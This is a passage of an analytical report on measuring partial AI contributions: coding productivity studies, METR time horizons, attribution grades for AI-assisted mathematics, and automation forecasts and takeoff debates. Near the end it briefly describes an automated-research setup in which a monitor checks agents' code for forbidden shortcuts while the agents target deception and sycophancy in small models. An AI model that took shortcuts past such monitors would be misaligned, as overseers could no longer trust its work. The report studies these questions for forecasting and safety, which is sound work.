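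### More changes, fewer releases

None of these measures shows how much more software people get. In June 2025, the head of technology at the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with enough data to analyse, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

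To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose about 12% when developers adopted AI and grew further as they used it more. By April 2026, AI had multiplied output by an estimated 1.46. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once and may or may not have come from AI, so the full effect is between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

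The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The study found no sign of a sudden fall in quality, although it could have missed slow damage. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A count of merged changes would not show their size, their quality or how they were reviewed.

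The study also looked for jumps when better models came out. Many programmers regarded Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as big advances, but AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after either release. This is weak evidence against a jump, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after Opus 4.6, and the comparison would miss a benefit that reached everybody at once. The study also covers only one company, an unusually favourable case, where developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

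Demirer and colleagues followed coding work from the first commit to public use. They combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with logs of their AI use, and compared developers who took up AI with similar ones. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. MIT Sloan reports that this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. In both accounts, most of the gain in coding did not carry through to releases. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use.

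They explain this by human bottlenecks, and estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25. A simple version with equal weights shows what that means. If A is AI's contribution, H is people's, and both start at 1:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising A by 180% while H stays the same raises output by 24%. Even unlimited AI would raise it by only 26%. If AI later took over the human part as well, that limit would disappear and there would be a real jump in effects, as in the ten-step job. Commits alone would not show the size of that jump.

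The two studies are compatible, since a merged change is a stage between a commit and a release. Neither is a randomised experiment, so people may have taken up AI because they already expected to write more code. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because the number of changes in each can vary widely.

### Who was surprised

A forecaster who started from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 and used the original paper's seven-month doubling time would have expected about seven hours by November 2026. The published version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put that year's doubling time at about 135 days. Extending that rate to November 2026 gives about 23 hours, close to METR's figure of up to 27. The match is partly luck because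 the tasks changed, but forecasters using the curve could still have foreseen, more than a year ahead, agents that could finish a day's work.

The curve was well known. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." By February 2026 it was in the general news, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the mood had gone from feverish to panicked after the latest results. The horizon had risen from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours in about ten weeks. At a doubling time of 131 days, that rise would have taken about five months, so the discontinuity was less than three months. The uncertainty in either measurement could account for the whole discontinuity.

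People who followed the curve closely had the right measure but misjudged its speed, in both directions. Greenblatt had found some of the arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025 reasonably compelling, but GPT-5 fell far short of that. In early 2026, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, Cotra admitted that a forecast only a month old had been too low.

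Other measures tracked the progress of coding agents less well. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Critics could fairly point out that it wasn't, but the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of whether coding agents had stalled. An experiment from early 2025, cited by He and colleagues, found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. It tested the tools of the time on mature projects, so it provided little evidence about the agents of a year later.

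The absence of AI names in Git doesn't seem to have caused any of these errors, because the forecasters were reading test results and programmers knew what their own tools did. An outsider who searched commits for AI co-authors would have dated AI use too late and greatly underestimated it, but could have corrected that impression by checking the public horizon figures.

A bigger surprise came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who are professional AI forecasters, called a speed-up of that size "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised, but conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone were consistent with a steady pace apart from one step. The acceleration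 was clear only when the data included Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR's public curve leaves out. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from competitors.

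## Ways to measure and record partial AI contributions

A byline or a commit shows whose name goes on the work, and an all-or-nothing benchmark shows only whether the AI finished the task. In 2026 several groups, many of them mathematicians, proposed ways to record how much of a piece of work AI did.

### Grades for autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues, who built Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent, grade AI-assisted mathematics on two scales. A letter gives the degree of autonomy:

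- H (primarily human): people supplied the core mathematics, and AI did at most minor work, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs.
- C (collaboration): people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A (essentially autonomous): AI generated the core mathematics with no essential human intervention.

A number from 0 to 4 gives the mathematical significance of a result. Level 0 would suit an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise, and level 1 is new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 is publishable in a respectable journal, level 3 belongs in one of the top five, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because autonomy is rated separately, a machine can get the highest rating for working alone without seeming to have done anything important. Three of Aletheia's four new answers to Erdős problems were rated A0, and the fourth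 was rated A1.

The paper on eigenweights is A2, because people only posed the questions and wrote the exposition. The paper on interacting particles, by the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, is C2, because both they and Aletheia did essential work. Each paper also has a "human-AI interaction card", which lists who did what, in order:

| Paper | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
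| Eigenweights (A2) | asked for the constants for one type of group | solved it |
| | asked about a second type | solved it with a variant of the same method |
| | asked about a third type | solved it the same way |
| Interacting particles (C2) | asked for a proof of an inequality | proved it |
| | asked for a harder extension | outlined a proof, with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas |
| | worked out the details and found simpler proofs | |

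The cards link to the raw prompts and outputs, so a sceptical reader can check them. The cards are much more informative than the phrase "human in the loop", but they leave out failures. For example, Lee and Seo's harder question was also given to other models. Only Aletheia's answer was useful, and the card doesn't mention the other models.

The letter can also depend on a guess about what people could have done without AI. Aletheia found a better bound than several mathematicians had for a paper on decision-making algorithms. Feng and colleagues still grade the paper H2, because AI's part was small and they think the human authors could have supplied it. The grade is defensible because the weaker human bound was enough for the paper's main result, but nobody had found the better bound without AI.

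They also raise a harder case, in which a conversation with an AI may lead a mathematician to the key idea although the AI makes no real mathematical contribution. They would grade this H, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. If this became common, AI could be prompting half the ideas in a field while every paper was still graded H, as it would have been in 2015.

### Grades for each step

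A single letter for a whole paper also combines stages in which people and AI had very different roles, so Tian and Narayanan give each stage its own code. F-0 means people formulated the problem, and F-2 means AI did. S-0 means AI answered a direct prompt, S-1 means it worked through a long exchange with people, and S-2 means it ran inside an automated search. Other codes cover how the reasoning and any computation were checked, and who wrote the explanation.

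Under these codes, the eigenweights paper would be F-0 for its human-posed question and S-2 for Aletheia's automated loop. Its writing would be T-1 or T-2, depending on how much of Aletheia's text survived. Tian and Narayanan put an asterisk on any code they inferred rather than found in the paper's own disclosures, so older papers would need many asterisks.

Other researchers have graded working methods instead of finished papers. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes five levels of AI use in mathematics and machine learning. In *ZGCM-1*, Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues (2026) use a different five-level scale to rate how they built a small open language model at two Chinese institutes.

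| Level | *The Agentic Researcher* | *ZGCM-1* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no AI | (not used) |
| 1 | a chatbot answers questions | AI helps with individual steps |
| 2 | AI writes code or text but doesn't run it | AI follows set procedures, and people handle exceptions |
| 3 | an agent carries out a task, and the researcher reviews it and sets the next | AI manages routine work, and people approve important decisions |
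| 4 | an agent runs experiments for hours or days under a research plan | AI plans and carries out work towards goals that people set |
| 5 | (not used) | AI also chooses the research goals |

Level 4 means roughly the same on both scales, but only one of them goes higher. Level 2 means quite different things on the two scales. An agent that runs the same data-cleaning script every night fits level 2 in *ZGCM-1* but not in *The Agentic Researcher*, where level 2 excludes agents that run code.

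Zimmer and colleagues say that a researcher may use several levels within one project, and the levels for ZGCM-1 ranged from 2 to 4. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each kind. The team put running experiments and deploying the model at level 4, seven other kinds at level 3, and designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithms at level 2. None of the nine rated either design task above 3.

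The average of the 11 agreed levels is 3. If a company published only this figure, readers couldn't tell that people still directed the design work. If all seven level-3 tasks rose to level 4 the next year, the average would rise to 3.6, but the design tasks would still be at level 2. Forecasting when AI could build a model alone would require the lowest level, which wouldn't have changed.

The average is dubious anyway, because the levels only rank tasks. The step from 2 to 3 may be much bigger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4. The ratings are also subjective, as *ZGCM-1* acknowledges, and they come from people who built the workflow and present it as one of the project's highlights.

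### Labels on Hexagon

Hexagon, a repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science that is still in beta, displays two labels with each work. The first shows whether the text came mainly from humans or AI. The second shows whether people understand all, some or none of the work's parts.

Anthropic's 3-SAT paper has the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". A November paper on Hadamard matrices, contributed by one mathematician to Hexagon's *Quantum Physics* listing, has the same two labels. Without Anthropic's separate provenance statement, a reader couldn't tell whether the two papers had similar origins, because the text label covers only who wrote the sentences, not who had the idea. Detectors of AI prose can't show who had the idea either.

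The label for understanding is more novel. A 37-page paper in the same listing is marked "Human understanding: no parts", although some of its results rest on written proofs that no computer has checked. Readers would want to know this before relying on those proofs, and a byline could not convey it. However, Hexagon does not do peer review, and its moderators have no obvious way to test what a contributor understands.

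### Subtracting what AI could have done

All these records depend on people being honest about their use of AI. To avoid this problem, Guo (2026) proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that evaluators judging a paper as a human contribution subtract every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The remaining credit would be for things like choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept.

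An author would then gain nothing by hiding AI use, since a routine lemma earns no credit whether a person or an AI proved it. Guo thinks evaluators can't reliably detect hidden use from prose style, so he would apply the same baseline to every paper. He would still have authors disclose substantive AI use and say what the AI was used for, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof.

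The proposal measures what AI could have done, which may be very different from what it did. Suppose a paper has ten lemmas, all proved by hand. If the standard tools of 2025 can prove three of them and those of 2026 can prove seven, the author's credit falls from seven lemmas to three, even though the paper hasn't changed. That seems harsh on the author, but it could be quite useful to a forecaster, as long as someone records which tools were standard on which date.

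Reproducing a component is also easier than finding it. If a paper states a lemma, the lemma is probably true and worth proving, so an AI asked to reproduce it doesn't have to work out what to prove. AI might reproduce all ten lemmas one at a time and still be unable to produce the paper. Guo's rule partly accounts for this by leaving some credit for organising a theory, but evaluators would have to decide how much.

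### Removing the human part

A more direct test is to remove one contribution and see whether the work still succeeds. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, one of the two researchers on the 3SUM byline, tried this in October 2026 with her group's unpublished notes.

She had believed for years that a set of conjectures from 2019 about matrix calculations was false, and had an approach for refuting them. The approach needed a suitable tensor, a kind of mathematical array used to build fast matrix algorithms. She tried one family of tensors and her doctoral student Shyan Akmal tried a few more, but none worked. Akmal wrote up the attempts in notes that nobody had touched since March 2023. Anthropic's internal model later used the same approach to reach the 3SUM result.

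Vassilevska Williams gave two public models the notes, the paper that posed the conjectures, and a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith containing two tensors that the group had not tried. She told them to refute the conjectures using the approach in the notes and one of the two tensors. The models had no access to the internet or to her earlier chats. She then repeated the test without the notes.

| Files supplied | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
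|---|---|---|
| notes and both papers | succeeded in its only run, in about 20 minutes | succeeded in its only run, in 27 minutes |
| both papers only | failed in all three runs | failed in all three runs |

Given the notes and a second prompt, the models extended the method to a problem about finding triangles in networks. This took Fable about 31 minutes and Opus about 45. The 3SUM result then followed from steps that researchers already knew. Vassilevska Williams concluded that her group had been about one "Claude-hour" away from it. When she asked the models to draw the final conclusion, both did so correctly but expressed doubt about it because it was so surprising.

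The notes clearly seem to have helped. If they had made no difference, the chance that the two successes in eight runs would be the two runs with notes is one in 28. But the six failures without notes don't show that the public models needed them, since a model with a 30% chance of success on each try would fail six times in a row about 12% of the time.

Hindsight is a bigger problem than the small number of runs. By October, Vassilevska Williams knew which approach worked and which tensors to try. Both versions of the test included Coppersmith's paper and the instruction to use one of its tensors, so the test doesn't show how much that hint helped. It may have helped a great deal, because the earlier attempts had failed for lack of the right tensor. She argues that her group already knew the 1982 paper and that somebody would have tried it eventually, which is plausible, but nobody did for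 more than three years.

The test also complicates the claim that the internal model had "no human input". The claim was true of the session, and there is no sign that the model had seen the notes. But people had already worked out the same approach, which two public models apparently needed and a stronger model did not, so the human share of the discovery depends on the model. Vassilevska Williams goes further and says that Claude could not have found the result without her field's earlier work and intuitions. Her test can't establish that, because it removed only one set of notes and left the rest of the field's published work in the models' training.

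Removal tests also cannot divide up the credit. Suppose the refutation needs both the notes and the right tensor. Removing either one reduces the chance of success from 100% to zero, so each appears to deserve all the credit, and the shares add up to 200%. But if two colleagues had each written the same notes, removing either set alone would change nothing, so neither colleague would appear to deserve any credit.

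Researchers can also keep the human part the same and change the AI. Feng and colleagues gave the prompts behind their papers to Deep Think, a system with the same underlying model as Aletheia and a similar total amount of computing. It failed on all three eigenweights prompts. For the paper on interacting particles, it proved the first inequality but failed on the harder extension. The eigenweights paper's A2 grade therefore applies only to Aletheia, since the same three prompts would not have produced a paper with Deep Think.

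### Cost, gaming and adoption

An interaction card takes little work when the whole exchange is three questions and three answers, but many exchanges are much longer. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines an argument that emerges after hundreds or perhaps thousands of prompts, and asks who contributed what. He proposes a website where mathematicians would examine, correct and attribute such results in public. Feng and colleagues accept that their cards won't suit every case, and suggest that papers graded C or A should at least come with the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas.

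Checking the records would take more work than writing them. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 028*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, that arXiv received about 40,400 papers in September 2026, compared with 9,900 in the same month ten years earlier. If a moderator spent ten minutes checking each paper's account of AI use, the September papers would take about 6,700 hours, or about 42 people working full-time for a month. In October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month to cope with the volume it already had.

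Without checks, authors can game most of these records. A team could spend weeks guiding a model to a proof, then open a new session, ask one well-chosen question and publish only that transcript. Vassilevska Williams's first prompt shows how misleading such a transcript could be. The prompt is a few sentences long, but the attached file contains years of human work. A card that listed only the request and the answer would leave out that file and look much like the card for the A2 paper.

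Different ways of recording contributions create different incentives. A company would like an A, but a mathematician who wants a job may prefer an H, and Guo's rule would give authors a reason to describe their choice of problem as a stroke of genius. Removal tests are harder to fake because other people can repeat them if the researchers release the files and the models remain available.

Adoption is patchy, and some groups are moving the other way. GenRxiv, an archive for research largely generated by AI, asks authors to confirm that they have checked the work but not to say what the AI did. *Human Responsible* (2026), a template software policy from AI Contribution Policies, forbids notes about AI tools, whereas the Linux kernel has an "Assisted-by" line for them. Both GenRxiv and the template focus entirely on human responsibility, much as journals do with bylines. Feng and colleagues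 think any universal standard must come from mathematicians themselves, who haven't yet agreed on one.

### Comparing one year with another

A forecaster needs to repeat the same measurement several times, and none of these records was designed for that. The meaning of each record could change even if its wording stayed the same.

| Record | What could change from year to year |
|---|---|
| H, C and A grades | which human contributions count as essential |
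| Significance from 0 to 4 | what the top journals accept |
| Levels in *The Agentic Researcher* | what the tools that define them can do |
| Ratings in *ZGCM-1* | what the raters expect of AI |
| Hexagon labels | what counts as understanding a part |
| Guo's subtraction | which tools count as standard |
| Removal tests | whether the models have already seen the answer |

Grades on the significance scale, for example, could stay flat during rapid progress because the standards may rise too. In March 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. By the autumn, AI had refuted central assumptions of complexity theory, which would surely have earned at least a 3 by the standards of March. If such results become common, the top journals may stop accepting them, and the same proof could get a 2 in 2028.

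The autonomy letters should stay more consistent over time, since "no essential human intervention" doesn't depend on what journals like. But they are coarse, so a field could stay at C for years while AI's part grew from one lemma to nearly everything. Codes for each stage would show more of that change, especially if the same people regraded a sample of old papers each year to check whether their standards had changed. Anthropic's ratings of its own research are already a short series, though the public can't check whether staff applied the levels consistently.

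Removal tests could produce the most useful series, because each test records a success or a failure rather than an opinion. Researchers could keep a set of solved problems secret and give them to each new model with less and less help: first the full notes, then one hint, then only the question. As models improve, the amount of help they need should fall gradually, even if the all-or-nothing score stays at zero.

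Vassilevska Williams's test provides a first measurement for October 2026, when two public models needed the notes. Nobody can repeat it on the same problem, because the solution is now public and later models will probably have read it. Feng and colleagues call research problems "single use" for this reason. Tracking progress over time would require a large stock of finished mathematics that its discoverers agreed not to publish for years. They would risk losing the credit if somebody else, or an AI, solved the problems first.

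## Whether partial automation gives warning of full automation

Even a graded record kept every year would give warning only if AI usually progresses from doing part of a job to doing all of it. Chess, protein design and coding offer some evidence that it does, but radiology shows that it can also stop partway for years.

### Chess, protein design and coding compared

| | Chess | Protein design | Coding |
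|---|---|---|---|
| AI became a useful aid | about 1998 | 2022, or the late 1990s if Rosetta counts as AI | 2021 |
| People with AI did better than either alone | by 2005–08 | 2023 | between 2021 and 2025, depending on the work |
| People stopped adding anything | about 2013, at ordinary time limits | nobody has shown this | not yet |
| Full autonomy | 1997, if the test is beating the world champion | August 2026, if the job ends with a ranked list of designs | not yet for a whole job |
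| Lead time from useful aid to full autonomy | none | about four years | more than five years so far |
| Public signs | ratings and match results | published success rates | public tests, but few traces in Git |
| Explanation that fits best | threshold in the measure | real jump in capability, then a coarse record | coarse record, with a jump in effects possibly still to come |

Deep Blue, playing without human help, beat Kasparov a year before top chess players began competing with engines as partners, so a forecaster who waited for mixed teams to excel would have had no warning. Ratings gave a much better warning, since Deep Thought had reached grandmaster strength nine years before the match.

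Protein design is the best example of gradual automation. Biochemists used ProteinMPNN as an aid in 2022, and four years later Claude ran a version of the same program as one part of a campaign. In coding, people still do essential work, so the gap between partial and full automation is at least five years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, so anyone who extended the earlier trend would have expected more time than they got.

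Three cases can't show how often partial automation leads to full autonomy. Even if someone had picked them at random and all three had ended in full autonomy, the true rate could still be as low as 37%, since a rate of 37% would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). But the table includes these cases because AI did well at them, and only in chess have people stopped adding anything.

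Hindsight also affects which signs look important. Deep Thought's rating in 1988 looks like a nine-year warning because we know Kasparov lost in 1997. An observer who took Chess 4.7's win against a master in 1978 as the sign would have waited 19 years, and the win would have looked like a false alarm for most of that time.

### When AI stops partway

Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, deny that imperfect automation is a step towards perfect automation. They compare it to jumping halfway across a canyon. When the far side is clearly out of reach, they say one should build a bridge, by which they mean designing AI to work with experts instead of replacing them.

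Autor and Manyika base their argument on the difference between tools that work without oversight, such as an automatic gearbox, and tools that are useful only to someone with expertise, such as a stethoscope. A tool designed to replace an expert tends to be a bad assistant when it fails. Their example is Air France Flight 447 in June 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and a startled crew with little recent practice at flying by hand stalled the plane. If credit were assigned by minutes flown, the autopilot would get most of it, but the airline still needed pilots for the rest of the job.

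The canyon comparison fits medicine better than protein design, where the aids of 2022 became components of the autonomous system of 2026. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now." A year later CheXNet, a model that reads chest X-rays, beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, reports that both demand for radiologists and their wages were at all-time highs in September 2025.

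AI had been disappointing even as an aid to radiologists. In a 2024 study by MIT researchers that Autor and Manyika describe, a tool called CheXpert did better than two-thirds of radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. They often overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

A forecaster who knew exactly how well AI could read images would therefore have been wrong about radiology. Radiologists also use medical histories and conversations, which CheXpert could not process, and somebody has to be liable for mistakes. Radiologists train for at least four years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 could have qualified in 2020 and had a very good job market in 2025. If everyone had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would have been badly short of radiologists.

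This was a false alarm as career advice for at least nine years, but it may only have been early as a prediction about the technology. If AI learned to handle the histories and insurers agreed to cover its errors, the benchmark results of 2017 would look like a sign that most people had dismissed too soon.

Driverless cars look more like a long delay. Google began its project in 2009. In 2010 the journalist Timothy Lee made a bet with a friend about the future of autonomous vehicles, which did not come due until March 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of Phoenix in 2020. In April 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 250,000 paid trips a week, about five times as many as a year earlier.

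The project took 11 years to reach a public service in one area, and the service then grew quickly. Test cars could handle most ordinary traffic long before 2020. The remaining work was a long list of rare situations, as in the ten-step job with a very hard tenth step. Full autonomy has also arrived one city at a time, so there is no single date to predict.

Partial automation can even increase the number of people doing a job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Forty years ago, both occupations seemed likely to disappear because computers could do so much of their routine work.

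| Occupation | What computers took over | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | simple tasks, such as filing and arithmetic | down 32% | up 39% |
| Inventory clerks | skilled tasks, such as tracking stock and working out prices | up 175% | down 13% |

Automating the simple tasks left fewer people qualified for the remaining work, and their pay rose, whereas many more people could do the job when the skilled tasks were automated. A count of automated tasks would not have predicted either result, because it does not show which tasks were automated.

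These cases make the share of steps done by AI a less reliable warning of full automation. AI does most of the steps just before full autonomy, but it may also do most of them for decades without going further. It is more useful to know whether the remaining human steps are getting smaller. In radiology, they stayed much the same while AI improved at reading images.

### Why effects can jump when capability does not

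Employment and wages measure the effects of AI, and a short derivation shows why those effects can stay small for years while AI takes over more and more of a job.

Let the job take a person one unit of time, and let AI take over a share f of it at negligible cost. The person now spends 1 − f on each job, so in the same working time they can finish more jobs by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

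When AI does a share f of the job, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when f is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. If f rises from zero at a constant ten percentage points a year, output takes five years to double, two and a half years to double again and 15 months to double a third time.

The formula assumes that only people's time limits output, but in protein design, for example, laboratory tests take time too. The formula also assumes that the human steps take no longer than before, that AI's work is as good as a person's, and that somebody wants the extra output.

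Checking makes a big difference. If checking AI's part takes a share c of the time a person would have needed to do that part, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + cf)

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up if checking takes 10% as long as doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit from people's time | 10 |

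With checking, the speed-up can never exceed 1/c, which is 10 in this example. Going from 90% to 99% automation less than doubles the speed-up. But if people then stop checking, it rises from about 9 to 100 at once, even though AI has not improved. They might stop because AI has become reliable or because they are tired of checking, and the output figures would look the same at first in either case.

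Garicano finds a similar switch in a model of wages when there is more computing power than problems to use it on. If every problem still requires some human act, such as a judgment or a signature, people's time is scarce, everyone has work and all the income goes to labour. If AI can attempt problems without any human act, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. Removing this small requirement moves the economy from one outcome to the other, even if the AI's knowledge stays the same.

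In his account, radiology has not yet made this switch, because liability and the variety of real cases keep a person in each job. His model also allows job losses to be avoided if turning a messy need into a clear task costs less than AI's work on the task is worth. Firms will then keep creating new tasks until computing power is scarce again, and people can earn money by saving some of that computing power.

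### Fire alarms and gradual takeoff

If effects may come late and fast, people need to act on earlier signs. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that people won't do so. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as a person.

He begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees other people who look calm.

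Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects many signs of AGI before it arrives, but none that works like an alarm, because experts will be able to argue about each one. After Deep Blue's win, for instance, one could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than people had thought. He considers the second conclusion mostly correct.

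He also doubts that insiders can tell when a breakthrough is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These examples have the same weakness as the three case histories, because Yudkowsky picked them knowing how they ended. He concedes that other people said "fifty years" and were right.

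A comment under the essay compares the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the player should expect to need 20 more. A record of past progress is as useless as a list of past rolls if AGI depends on one lucky insight, but it should help if AGI requires many steps.

Coding has so far looked more like a series of steps. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reported early in 2026 that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year, so up to then a forecaster would have done better to assume that growth would continue at the same rate.

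In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be gradual. His reason was that before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, somebody will build slightly less powerful AI, which will already have changed the world in obvious ways.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss when the world economy normally grows by around 3%. Even so, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

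The speed-up formula makes this test less reassuring. When f rises steadily, output first doubles only after AI has taken over half the work. If human checking holds output down until the end, there may be no four-year doubling before the jump. World output is also an imprecise measure. If AI made half of all goods nearly free and left the rest as expensive as before, world output would look much the same whether the cheap goods cost a tenth or a ten-thousandth of their old price.

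Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay suggests why gradual progress could still end abruptly. Suppose doing a job without human help takes three abilities, and AI gains them one at a time. By the time it reaches human level at the third, it will probably be far better than people at the other two. The first system to do the whole job would then be superhuman at most of it, even though each ability improved gradually.

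Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates the lead time from the point where AI could readily do 20% of tasks to the point where it could do all of them, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Kind of work | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work in the world economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI research and development | not given | 10% | 30% | 70% |

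By these estimates, someone who noticed the 20% mark would have a 50% chance of at least three years' warning for the economy as a whole, and a 70% chance of at least that much for AI research. The warning is likely to be shorter for the economy because Davidson expects AI to take over AI research first, which would speed up everything that follows. The figures are one person's judgment, and he calls the three-month estimate especially shaky.

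### Missing records or unwillingness to act

Better records will help only if people act on them. Anyone could look up a chess program's rating in 1990 or a model's time horizon on coding tasks in 2025, but most people didn't. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several feats that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. AI has achieved them, but most people didn't conclude that AGI was close.

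This fits Yudkowsky's account, but people were also right to ignore some of those signs. AGI did not follow soon after Deep Blue, and radiology students who ignored the benchmarks did well. People who have seen several false alarms have a good reason to wait, besides the fear of looking foolish. It is hard for an observer to tell whether they are waiting for that reason or out of fear.

Agreeing beforehand on what counts as an alarm could reduce both problems. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% to 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns. Such predictions are useful because the people who made them can't easily explain the result away later. A comment under the essay adds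 that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so a sign might work better if institutions rehearsed their response to it.

OpenAI has an alarm of roughly this kind for AI research. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model meets this threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher an additional, highly capable research engineer, compared with 2024. The threshold is public, but OpenAI decides when a model has crossed it, and there is no agreement on what governments or other companies should do in response.

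Missing records are a bigger obstacle in AI research than in chess or coding. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, though the public version has a table of the important evidence it leaves out. Full publication would not have settled everything, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

### AI research

A late warning would be particularly harmful in AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development also shortens the time left to respond. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that the pace of development at Anthropic had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

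If the speed-up formula applied, a factor of two would mean that AI had taken on half of the working time, with a range of 23% to 67%. METR attributes only a majority of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused just over half of it, the factor would be about 1.5 and the share about a third, not far from the 26% of research and development that Claude led in August. But progress also depends on computing power, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the two shares may be close by coincidence.

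The clearest evidence that AI can do research steps comes from well-defined problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

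1. They read a survey of earlier work and the results so far.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

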